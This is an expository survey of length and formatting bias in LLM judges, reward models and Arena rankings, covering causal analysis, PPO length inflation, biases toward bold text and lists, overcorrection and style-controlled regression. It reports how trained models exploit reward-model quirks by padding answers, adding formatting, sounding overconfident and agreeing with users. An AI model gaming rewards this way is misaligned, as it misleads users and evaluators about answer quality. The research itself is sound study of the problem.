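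Content also has both a direct and a total effect on a judge's score. Suppose each useful point takes 50 words, and the score rises by 1 for each useful point and by 0.2 for every 100 words. One more point then raises the score by 1 directly and by 0.1 through length, for a total effect of 1.1. Only the direct effect of length, 0.2 per 100 words, measures length bias, because it is what the judge would add for words that contribute nothing.

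### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly because longer responses contain more information. They divide the quality that judge $e$ sees in response $z$ to instruction $x$ into two parts. Desirability, $D_e(z \mid x)$, is the probability that the judge accepts the response. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. Information mass, $H_e(z \mid x)$, is the amount of information in the response. It does depend on length, and the researchers measure it as conditional entropy. They assume that the two add up:

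$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x).$$

To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges a model's responses against a baseline. GPT-4 was also the judge, and its ordinary answers were the baseline, so a win rate of 50% means no change. Some prompts were meant to lower desirability by asking for biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic responses, or for ones full of unrelated detail. Entropy stayed about the same, but win rates fell well below 50%. Other prompts were meant to change only the amount of information. Concise responses won 16.0% of comparisons, and detailed ones won 65.8%.

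Human judges showed much the same preference for detail, so if it is a bias, they shared it. When 25 professionals and researchers with expertise in language models judged the responses, the concise ones had a win rate of 10.8% and the detailed ones 61.6%.

Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write answers in five ranges of length, and compared these with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

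| Requested words | Average words | Average entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.51 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.58 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.60 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.62 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.63 | 67.0% |

Entropy rises throughout the table, but the win rate drops at the end. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long responses lose desirability, for example by becoming less consistent. That's plausible, but it means that desirability depends on length, which their definition rules out. And the only evidence here that desirability fell is the lower win rate, which the fall is supposed to explain.

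The assumption that the two parts, desirability and information, add up is also largely untested, because the main experiments changed one part at a time. If they did add up, extra information would help a toxic response as much as a good one. Hu and colleagues themselves claim a positive effect of information only where low desirability doesn't interfere, which sounds more like an interaction than a sum.

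Entropy doesn't measure whether information is relevant or true. The responses full of unrelated detail had about as much entropy as the ordinary ones. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that compare answers about images, treats the preference for informative answers as a bias separate from length bias. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when informativeness was misleading in 32% of the pairs, but did only slightly better than guessing when it was misleading in half of them.

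Still, the experiments of Hu and colleagues make "length bias" a doubtful name for much of what researchers observe. If the term means a preference for longer responses beyond what their content justifies, it doesn't cover a preference that useful information fully explains. Hu and colleagues keep the term, though, and propose comparing each response with a reference of similar length. This stops a model from winning by padding its answers, but also from winning by adding useful detail that makes them longer, unless it fits more information into the same number of words.

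### Four hard cases

Two responses to a maths problem may both be correct while only one shows the working. A student can check each step, so the working is content, and the only way to make the responses equally long is to cut the working or pad the bare answer. Somebody who only needs the number for a spreadsheet has no use for the working and may well prefer the shorter response.

Repeating an answer makes it longer without adding information. When Hu and colleagues tripled the length of GPT-4's responses this way, the responses' win rate fell below 50%, so this judge did not reward length that came from plain repetition. But a judge may score obvious repetition lower and still reward padding that is harder to notice.

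When a user asks for one sentence, a paragraph fails the request however informative it is. Here length itself lowers desirability. Requests needn't mention length for this to happen. In one of the examples from Hu and colleagues, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. The GPT-4 judge chose an answer with hundreds of words of reasoning, whereas people chose a shorter one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe such cases with a reward that peaks at a different level of conciseness for each type of task, which we can write as

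$$r(x,y) = -\beta_x\,(c_y - \gamma_x)^2.$$

Here $c_y$ is how concise the response is, $\gamma_x$ is the best level of conciseness for the task, and $\beta_x > 0$ sets how quickly the reward falls as $c_y$ moves away from $\gamma_x$. A summary should have a higher $\gamma_x$ than a piece of creative writing. Over a mixture of tasks, the average effect of length could be close to zero even if judges cared about length on every task.

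Suppose a model turns a dense paragraph of instructions into numbered steps with a short heading for each. The response is now longer but has almost no new information, so in Hu and colleagues' terms any improvement must come from desirability. Preferring the list is reasonable if the steps help a reader follow the instructions and a bias if they only make the answer look organised, but the list could look the same in both cases.

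### The argument for removing length

The case for removing length from preference scores goes roughly like this:

1. Judges and reward models favour longer responses.
2. Length is not a quality in itself.
3. So whatever part of a score goes with length is an error.
4. Developers can exploit this error by making their models wordier.
5. Scores should therefore leave length out.

Longer responses tend to win preference comparisons. Hu and colleagues found that the preferred responses were generally longer across 14 preference datasets. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the preferred response was the longer one in 58% of pairs in a test set drawn from Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons, so a program that only counted words could match the human choice that often.

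The part of a score that goes with length isn't necessarily an error, even though length isn't a quality in itself. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early paper on length bias in reward models, presents a strong correlation between reward and length as contrary to human intent, because length alone shouldn't determine how helpful or harmless a response is. That's true, but a correlation doesn't mean that length alone determines the reward. Zhao and colleagues define length bias as favouring longer responses "irrespective of actual response quality", and the 58% can't show that judges did this, because the longer responses may have been better.

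The argument that length is a confounder is stronger when researchers measure quality separately from preference. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that the winning responses to clinical cases were systematically longer, but that preference was negatively associated with ratings of safety-critical qualities. The extra words don't seem to have made the answers safer. They could still have made them clearer or more complete in other respects, though few people would accept dangerous advice in exchange for that.

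Developers can also exploit a preference for length. GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues asked it for a concise answer to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. However, this is the total effect of the instruction, and some of the added detail may have been useful.

Dubois and colleagues also give an argument that holds even if the detail was useful. People read a benchmark as a ranking of models, and the ranking shouldn't depend too much on how somebody prompted them. A user who wants more detail can usually ask for it, so the length of a model's default answers is weak evidence of its abilities. This is a good reason to compare models at equal length. It's a weaker reason to remove length from a reward model, because there the developer is deciding what the default answers should be like, including how detailed they are.

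### Whether style is part of the value

In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert defends style against critics who dismissed RLHF as "just style transfer". He calls style "a never-ending source of human value" and points out that retelling known material can produce a bestseller such as *Sapiens*. He thinks style can't be cleanly separated from the information it conveys, and that RLHF would have some value even if it only made models more fun to use.

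He illustrates this with two versions of Tülu 3 explaining what RLHF is. The version without preference training writes a few plain paragraphs. The preference-trained version gives similar information in a longer answer, with numbered points and separate headings for applications and challenges. A newcomer might find the second answer much easier to use, but a score that removed the effects of length and formatting would reflect little of that advantage.

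But Lambert's argument is stronger support for treating style as part of quality than for treating length that way. He attributes Llama 3's success on Chatbot Arena to its personality, and describes its answers as *more* succinct than those of other models at the time. He also regards length bias as a common symptom of RLHF gone wrong. Many developers raised their scores on automatic chat benchmarks by making models chattier, but the models didn't improve proportionally on Arena and sometimes got worse at mathematics or coding.

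Lambert's example of good length is Starling Beta, a 2024 model that wrote longer answers after RLHF and climbed ten places on Arena. He concludes that the extra length helped voters. That is hard to establish from votes when the dispute is whether people vote for longer answers because they are more helpful. He also says that long answers can feel more thorough or even trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, which is what critics of length bias object to.

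So the disagreement is partly about whether a vote should measure how much people enjoyed an answer or how well it served them. If enjoyment is the standard, a pleasant style counts whatever its source, but if service is, a style that makes an answer feel thorough counts only when the answer is thorough. Lambert's defence is convincing for a layout that helps people find what they need, and much less so for length that only impresses a hurried reader.

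### Why votes alone can't settle it

*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French comparison site, describes stylistic bias as "difficult to disentangle from genuine user preference". For length, the difficulty goes beyond a shortage of data. Suppose again that each useful point takes 50 words, and that no response contains any padding. Three judges score responses as follows:

| | Added per useful point | Added per 100 words | Effect of a useful point in 50 words | Effect of 100 words of padding |
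|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values content only | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Values both | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Counts words | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

These judges agree on the score of every response in the dataset, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them the same vote probabilities. A million more votes on similar responses wouldn't tell them apart, even though they would react very differently to padding. For each judge, a regression on length alone gives a coefficient of 2.2 per 100 words. Suppose a new model uses 100 extra words to add two useful points to every answer. Subtracting 2.2 for the extra length removes its whole advantage, which is right for the judge who counts words but wrong for the one who values only content.

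Real data contain some padding, so the two effects aren't perfectly entangled. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out three conditions under which we can infer causes from observed votes. First, a recorded vote must be the one the person would give to that pair. Second, no hidden factor may influence both which responses people see and how they vote. Third, every combination of relevant features must occur in the data. Length makes the third condition hard to meet, because responses that are both complete and succinct are rare. The second is hard to meet when people write their own prompts, as the example of the medical experts shows.

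They also tested how strong correlations between two other attributes affect a reward model. They generated preferences from a known formula, weighting truthfulness at ¼ and instruction-following at ¾, and varied how closely the two were correlated in the training data. When the correlation was 0.6, the reward model judged 67.8% of new pairs correctly if they had the same correlation, but only 59.7% if the correlation was negative. With uncorrelated training data, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%. A developer who tested the model only on data like its training data would have seen very little of the problem.

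Ties can partly separate the effect of length from that of quality, because people consider the tied responses equally good. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, when the judges named a winner where human annotators had declared a tie, they picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. This suggests that length, or something that goes with it, influences the judges beyond what people see as quality. But the longer responses might contain improvements that the annotators thought too minor to break a tie.

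### Changing length while keeping the content

A randomized experiment could separate the three judges. Researchers would write four versions of each answer, with few or many useful points and few or many words, check that versions with the same points make the same claims, and show each judge a randomly chosen pair. The direct effect of length would come from comparing answers with the same points but different lengths, and the direct effect of content from comparing answers of the same length with different points. The design would also test whether the two effects add together, as Hu and colleagues assume. Researchers would also have to assign requests to judges at random, so that people who like long answers don't mostly judge requests that call for them.

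*JudgmentBench* tried something similar with lawyers. The outputs designed to be better were nearly always longer, so the researchers regenerated the worse ones to be longer and had returning annotators judge 300 of these reversed pairs. They assumed that being longer helps the better output as much as being shorter hurts it, and that all other differences stay the same. If $q$ is the advantage from quality and $l$ the advantage from length, the better output has an advantage of $q + l$ in the original pairs and $q - l$ in the reversed ones. *JudgmentBench* estimates the share from length, $l/(q+l)$, at about 66%. Since this is more than half, $q - l$ is negative, so on balance the lawyers chose the longer output even though it was meant to be worse.

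The regenerated outputs were new texts, so they may have contained more substance as well as more words. The researchers don't call the 66% a bias, because good legal work often deals with edge cases and details that take up space. They also note that lawyers may have used length as a shortcut; the median comparison took under two minutes.

Keeping the content the same is hard even when researchers try to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had GPT-4o rewrite responses to change one attribute and nothing else, then measured how a reward model's score changed. But GPT-4o also made other changes, such as correcting typos, so comparing an original with its rewrite counts the effect of those corrections as part of the attribute's effect. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the response a second time to restore the attribute, and compare the two rewrites. Both have corrected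 typos, so the effect of the corrections cancels out.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a sentiment classifier, which should ignore length, using film reviews selected so that positive ones tended to be longer. In a simple comparison of long and short reviews, the estimated effect of length grew with this artificial correlation, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. The simple comparison also produced much larger estimates than the double rewrite on real reward models. They suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly a product of careless measurement.

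The side effects of rewriting cancel out only if they are the same in both directions. GPT-4o probably corrects typos whether it is lengthening or shortening a text. It is less likely to treat content the same way, since the easiest way to lengthen an answer is to add explanation and to shorten it, to leave something out. The two rewrites would then differ in content as well as length. If the added material raises the reward model's score, the direct effect of length is even smaller than the double-rewrite estimate, but if the material is wrong or irrelevant, the effect could be larger.

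Even a perfect experiment showing that length directly affects votes would not show that people are wrong to prefer longer answers, because a longer explanation can be easier to follow than a terse one that makes the same claims. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to test what people understood, or ask them to vote again after using the answer.

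## How much length and formatting drive reward models

Longer responses win somewhat more than half of human votes. A reward model trained on those votes could reproduce this slight preference or exaggerate it, and developers then train a language model to increase the reward. Several research teams had noticed that models write longer responses after RLHF, but they mostly blamed the training algorithm. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues traced the increase in length mainly to the reward models.

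### Comparing rewards at equal length

Singhal and colleagues studied three datasets whose preference labels come from different sources. WebGPT has about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack pairs answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites and counts the one with more upvotes as preferred. In RLCD, a language model writes both responses, and the one written under an instruction to be, for example, unhelpful counts as rejected.

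For each dataset they trained a reward model, then used it to train a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common choice for RLHF at the time. Responses became longer on all three datasets, and on WebGPT the average rose from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230. The reward rose too, so the researchers asked how much of that gain would remain if responses had stayed the same length. They worked it out in four steps:

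1. Sort the responses from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide.
2. In each bucket, subtract the average reward before PPO from the average reward after it.
3. Average these differences, giving each bucket a weight equal to the number of responses in it from both models together.
4. Divide the result by the total gain in reward.

An invented example with only two buckets shows what the ratio captures.

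| | Average reward before | Average reward after | Share of responses before | Share of responses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short responses | 0.0 | 0.1 | 80% | 20% |
| Long responses | 1.0 | 1.1 | 20% | 80% |

The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. Within each length bucket it rises by only 0.1, so the ratio of within-bucket gain to total gain is 0.1/0.7, or 14%. The other 86% of the gain comes from writing more long responses, which already scored higher before training.

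When responses of equal length were compared, 2.0% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. The Stack model's gain may have depended less on length because its responses were already close to the maximum length before PPO.

The 2.0% figure is fragile because PPO had lengthened the responses on WebGPT and Stack so much that few buckets contained responses from both models. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average WebGPT response to 120 tokens. The ratio was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 19.1% on RLCD and 56.5% on Stack. Length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD, but the total gain was much smaller, falling from 0.82 to 0.20 on WebGPT.

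The method also counts any useful content that comes with extra length as an effect of length. A ratio of 2% therefore means that nearly all of the reward gain from PPO came with longer responses, not that 98% of the gain was bias.

### A reward that only counts tokens

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the response says:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

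This reward is highest when the response is $L$ tokens long. They set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and ran PPO as before. For comparison, they also had the starting model write eight responses to each prompt and kept the longest. The table gives win rates against the starting model's ordinary responses, with average lengths in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
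| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118 tokens) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight, no PPO | 48% (141 tokens) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on every dataset. Each win rate comes from 500 prompts, so its standard error is roughly 2 points, which is enough to explain the differences between the first two rows.

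However, the judges were language models standing in for human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these judges may favour length. If they do, a model can win with longer responses that are no better. The third row suggests that a preference for length doesn't fully explain the wins. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight responses were longer than those from length-only PPO, yet they won far less often. Training for length must have changed something else that the judges liked.

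The researchers suspect the KL penalty explains why the model adds description instead of repeating sentences. Repetition is an easy way to fill space, but the starting model would rarely do it, so it incurs a larger penalty than adding description. When they removed the penalty, responses on RLCD grew to 163 tokens and the win rate dropped to 51%.

A small model trained with a length-only reward may have learned to give fuller answers, or its answers may only have looked fuller to the simulated judges. Human votes on the same responses would show whether people agreed with the judges, but someone would still have to check whether the added claims were true. The similar win rates also don't mean that the two rewards led to the same behaviour. On WebGPT, the learned reward produced responses almost twice as long as the length-only reward did, with practically the same win rate.

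### How a slight imbalance grows

The preference for length was much weaker in the data than in the reward models. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between reward and length among eight responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't explain the correlation.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
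| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |

WebGPT has the smallest imbalance in its data but the strongest correlation and the largest growth in length. This is less odd than it looks, because a correlation depends on what else the reward model has learned. Suppose the reward is $r = b\,\ell + u$, where $\ell$ is length, $b$ is the reward per token and $u$ is everything unrelated to length. The correlation is then

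$$\rho = \frac{b\,\sigma_\ell}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_\ell^2 + \sigma_u^2}},$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ and $\sigma_u$ are the standard deviations of $\ell$ and $u$. If the reward model has learned little besides length, $\sigma_u$ is small and the correlation is high, even when $b$ is small too. WebGPT fits this description. Its reward model identified the preferred response in only 61.5% of test pairs, not much better than the 55.7% that always choosing the longer one achieves. The figures for the Stack and RLCD reward models were 70% and 80%.

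The training process shows a similar pattern. For each training pair, the researchers tracked how far the reward model scored the preferred response above the rejected one. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned almost nothing from them. When the model scored one response far above the other, the higher-scoring response was usually the longer one, whether or not people had preferred it. A small set of easy pairs, in which people preferred the longer response, may therefore have shaped much of what the model learned.

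Removing preference pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often nearly eliminated the correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack, which suggests that the imbalance had caused it there. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so balancing the pairs this way doesn't guarantee that a reward model will ignore length.

PPO then amplifies whatever the reward model has learned. The exact solution of the RLHF objective, from which Rafailov and colleagues derived their method, implies that for two responses to the same prompt

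$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{\,(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a reward model scores responses only by length, and the longer of two responses wins 55.7% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, it should score the longer one $\ln(0.557/0.443) \approx 0.23$ higher. Singhal and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.04$, so training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the longer response over the shorter one by $e^{0.23/0.04}$, or about 300. With their stronger penalty, $\beta = 0.12$, the factor is only about 7. Actual training runs stop well short of the optimum, but they move in this direction. Training to maximise reward can therefore make shorter responses rare even when voters prefer them almost half the time.

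### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

Formatting can produce the same effect. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted how often preferred and rejected responses contained various features. The preferences came from human votes in the Chatbot Arena data and from GPT-4 in the AlpacaEval data.

| Share of responses containing | Arena, preferred | Arena, rejected | AlpacaEval, preferred | AlpacaEval, rejected |
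|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| A list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| An exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| A link | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| An emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

People and GPT-4 both chose responses with bold text and lists more often. Human choices also leaned toward links and emojis, though Zhang and colleagues conclude that people don't share GPT-4's preference for them. The human lean was only about a tenth of a percentage point, and both features are too rare for the data to show much about them. These differences don't isolate the effect of formatting, since better models may also use more of it. The two judges also saw different responses, which could explain part of the gap between them.

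For a more controlled test, the researchers took responses that contained a feature and removed only that feature. They made 200 pairs for each feature and gave them to GPT-4 and six open models that score or compare responses. The percentages are for four of these seven judges and show how often each chose the version with the feature, counting a tie as half.

| | Bold text | List | Link | Emoji |
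|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 75.0% | 97.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 27.0% | 55.0% |

Nearly all the models had a bias towards bold text, but they differed on the other features. FsfairX, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, had a strong bias against emojis, which were also slightly more common among the rejected responses in its training data. ArmoRM, which scores several attributes of a response and then combines the scores, had no bias for or against lists but had a bias against links.

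These win rates show how consistently a model favours a feature but not how strongly. If a model added 0.001 to the score for bold text, the bold version would win every time between two otherwise identical responses, though the bonus would almost never outweigh a difference in content. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which GPT-4 chose worse content because it was in bold, but they don't estimate how often this happens. They also treat 50% as the unbiased result for every feature. That seems right for exclamation marks, but lists and links can be useful, so some preference for them may be justified. People didn't judge these pairs, so we don't know whether they would have picked the bold version as consistently as the models did.

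### Fewer than one biased pair in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They began with pairs from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scores responses on four criteria, including truthfulness and helpfulness. They removed the examples that contained the formatting feature being tested, then added a few pairs that differed only in that feature, with the formatted version marked as preferred. After training a reward model on each mixture, they measured how often it chose the formatted version in new pairs.

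| Biased pairs added | Chooses bold text | Chooses lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

One biased pair in about 700 was enough to raise the preference for lists from 51.0% to 71.5%. The set-up made this easy because the added pairs differed only in formatting, so the reward model could fit them only by rewarding the format, and no well-formatted response lost in the rest of the data. Well-formatted responses often lose in ordinary preference data, so a few hundred biased votes would probably matter less there.

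The researchers then used a reward model with both biases to train language models with offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the responses, the reward model ranks them, and training uses this fixed set. Iterative DPO runs in rounds, and the updated model writes new responses for each round. Iterative DPO and PPO both led to more bold text and lists than offline DPO. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the iterative model was about as biased as the offline model was after 60,000. Training on more responses from the starting model added little bias, while training on responses from an updated model increased it further. Zhang and colleagues think this happens because adding formatting is easier than improving the content.

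When the starting model already used a lot of formatting, offline DPO made it use more, even with the reward model trained on the cleaned data. A developer could easily miss such a bias in testing. In RewardBench, a common test of reward models, fewer than 2% of the pairs in any category had bold text in only one response, so a strong preference for bold would barely change the score.

### Which reward models still favour long answers

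Since these experiments, developers have tried to remove the preference for length from their training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and one from 2023 based on DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model.

They used school maths problems, where it's clear whether an answer is right. Llama 3.1 8B generated 100 solutions to each problem, from which the researchers picked a correct one (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two or three times as long without changing the answer, which brought the average to 477 words. A reward model that ignores verbosity should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is concise or verbose.

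| Reward model | Prefers concise correct to incorrect | Prefers verbose correct to incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

Only DeBERTa still favoured verbosity. It couldn't tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so its 83.7% probably reflects length rather than correctness. The design didn't include a verbose incorrect solution, which would have tested this directly.

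All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, and AllenAI-Llama-8B was barely better than chance. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection and attribute it to training data that the developers had curated to discourage verbosity. This is plausible, but the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the long versions may also have introduced mistakes. It may be right for a reward model to score a 477-word answer to a school problem lower than a short one, but it shouldn't score a correct answer below a wrong one.

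In the same paper, all five reward models tended to give higher rewards to longer responses across RewardBench 2, with correlations of 0.61 for DeBERTa and 0.27 to 0.47 for the others. These correlations don't necessarily contradict the previous result, because they pool responses to different prompts, and reward levels aren't comparable between prompts. The longer responses may also have been better.

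Training depends on how a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues measured this with 64 responses to each prompt. The correlation between length and reward, ignoring sign, averaged 0.10 across the five models on AlpacaEval prompts and 0.08 on maths problems. Singhal and colleagues had found 0.55 to 0.72 with the same kind of comparison. The two studies used different prompts and different models to write the responses, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large. Length by itself seems to have much less influence on current reward models than it did in 2023, and on some tasks it counts against a response.

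### Other cues that affect the reward

Reward models' scores also vary with how closely a response resembles a particular language model's writing. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses to real user prompts and computed how probable each one was under each of ten language models, compared with the median of the other nine. A response with a high value for Qwen, for example, reads more like Qwen's writing than the other models'. The reward models' scores correlated weakly with these values on average (0.08 to 0.12), but the correlations were 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. The newer reward models were no less sensitive than DeBERTa. Fein and colleagues see this as contamination by familiar styles. But some of these language models may write better answers, in which case a reward model that judged quality perfectly would also favour text that resembles theirs.

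The same reward models penalize hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", they scored it above an incorrect answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. They also tend to favor answers that agree with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model otherwise got right, the reward models favored the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time.

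Reducing one of these preferences may strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and deducted a fixed amount of reward for every 100 tokens. Responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the deduction, neither confidence nor accuracy changed during training, so the deduction caused these changes.

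Lamparth and colleagues argue that the model made up for the lost reward by sounding more certain, which fits the reward models' tendency to penalize hedged answers. A simpler possibility is that a model trained to be brief drops caveats and stops working through questions before answering because both take up space, even if sounding confident doesn't raise its reward. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by repeating the training with a reward model that doesn't penalize hedging.

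Recent methods of collecting preference data can also create new shortcuts. Some developers skip the judge and let a large model write every chosen response and a smaller model from the same family write every rejected one. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why this is risky. If the larger model uses some feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, that feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

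$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If 90% of the larger model's responses and 30% of the smaller one's have headings, for instance, the accuracy is 80%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower it.

The length imbalance between chosen and rejected responses can be far greater than in the data Singhal and colleagues studied. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer in 81.7% of pairs, compared with 55.3% in a dataset built from many models and a judge. Two pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such imbalance, with the chosen response longer in 47.7% and 43.8% of cases, but formatting could still reveal which response was chosen. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected answers to maths problems using features such as bold text and hash signs, but not length. It scored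 83% for one pair of generating models and 100% for another, where guessing would score 50%.

A model doesn't necessarily learn every shortcut in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *UNMASK* by editing surface features out of text while keeping its meaning. Of ten features that correlated with the labels, one text classifier relied on nine and another, trained on the same data, relied on six. Curci and colleagues considered such edits impractical for a large and varied preference dataset, so their evidence is indirect. When they trained models with DPO on data from a single pair of generators, without a judge, the models learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more accurately than with judged data, but did worse on benchmarks. Drawing the responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, improved the average benchmark score for three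 of the four models they trained. The gains remained well below those from judged data, so having only two generators explains at most part of the weaker benchmark performance.

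## Controlling for length and style in model rankings

Leaderboards that rank models by votes partly reflect voters' preferences for length and formatting, so a developer can raise a model's rank by changing how it writes. Style control estimates how much style affects the votes and removes that effect from each model's score. The best-known version comes from *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post by LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena (now Arena).

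### Adding style to the regression

An ordinary Arena ranking gives each model one coefficient, $\beta$, for its strength. When models $a$ and $b$ answer the same prompt, Bradley–Terry puts the chance that $a$ wins the vote at

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(\beta_a - \beta_b).$$

This is a logistic regression with one variable per model. For each vote, the variable is 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. Fitting the regression finds the coefficients that make the recorded votes most likely.

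Style control adds the differences in style between the two responses:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\Big(\beta_a - \beta_b + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big).$$

Here $z_k$ is the difference in style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's effect, which is the same for every model. LMSYS used four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The procedure estimates $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together. Ranking the models by $\beta$ then compares them as if every $z_k$ were zero.

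Suppose model W beats model T in 60% of votes, an advantage of 0.41 in log odds, and W's responses are always one unit longer. If a regression on all the votes estimates that one unit of length adds 0.25, W's strength accounts for the remaining 0.16. W still ranks above T, but the regression predicts that it would win only 54% of votes at equal length.

LMSYS measured the difference in length relative to the total length of both responses:

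$$z_{\text{length}} = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{\ell_a - \ell_b}{\ell_a + \ell_b}\right).$$

For responses of 500 and 520 tokens, the fraction is −20/1,020, or about −0.02. For responses of 20 and 40 tokens, it is −20/60, or about −0.33. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Voters would hardly notice that difference in the longer pair, but in the shorter pair one response is twice as long as the other.

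### Which models moved

Length was the dominant style factor, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer responses tend to contain more lists. Leaving out formatting raised the coefficient for length only slightly, to 0.267.

The table shows how some models' ranks changed. Models can share a rank.

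| | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, both small models, ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the controls for length and formatting, and well below it afterward. Claude 3 Opus rose six places, mostly because of the control for formatting, even though length generally affects votes much more. LMSYS also describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but its overall rank didn't change with both controls. It did rise from fourth to third on a subset of hard prompts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second into a tie for first.

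### What the length coefficient means in votes

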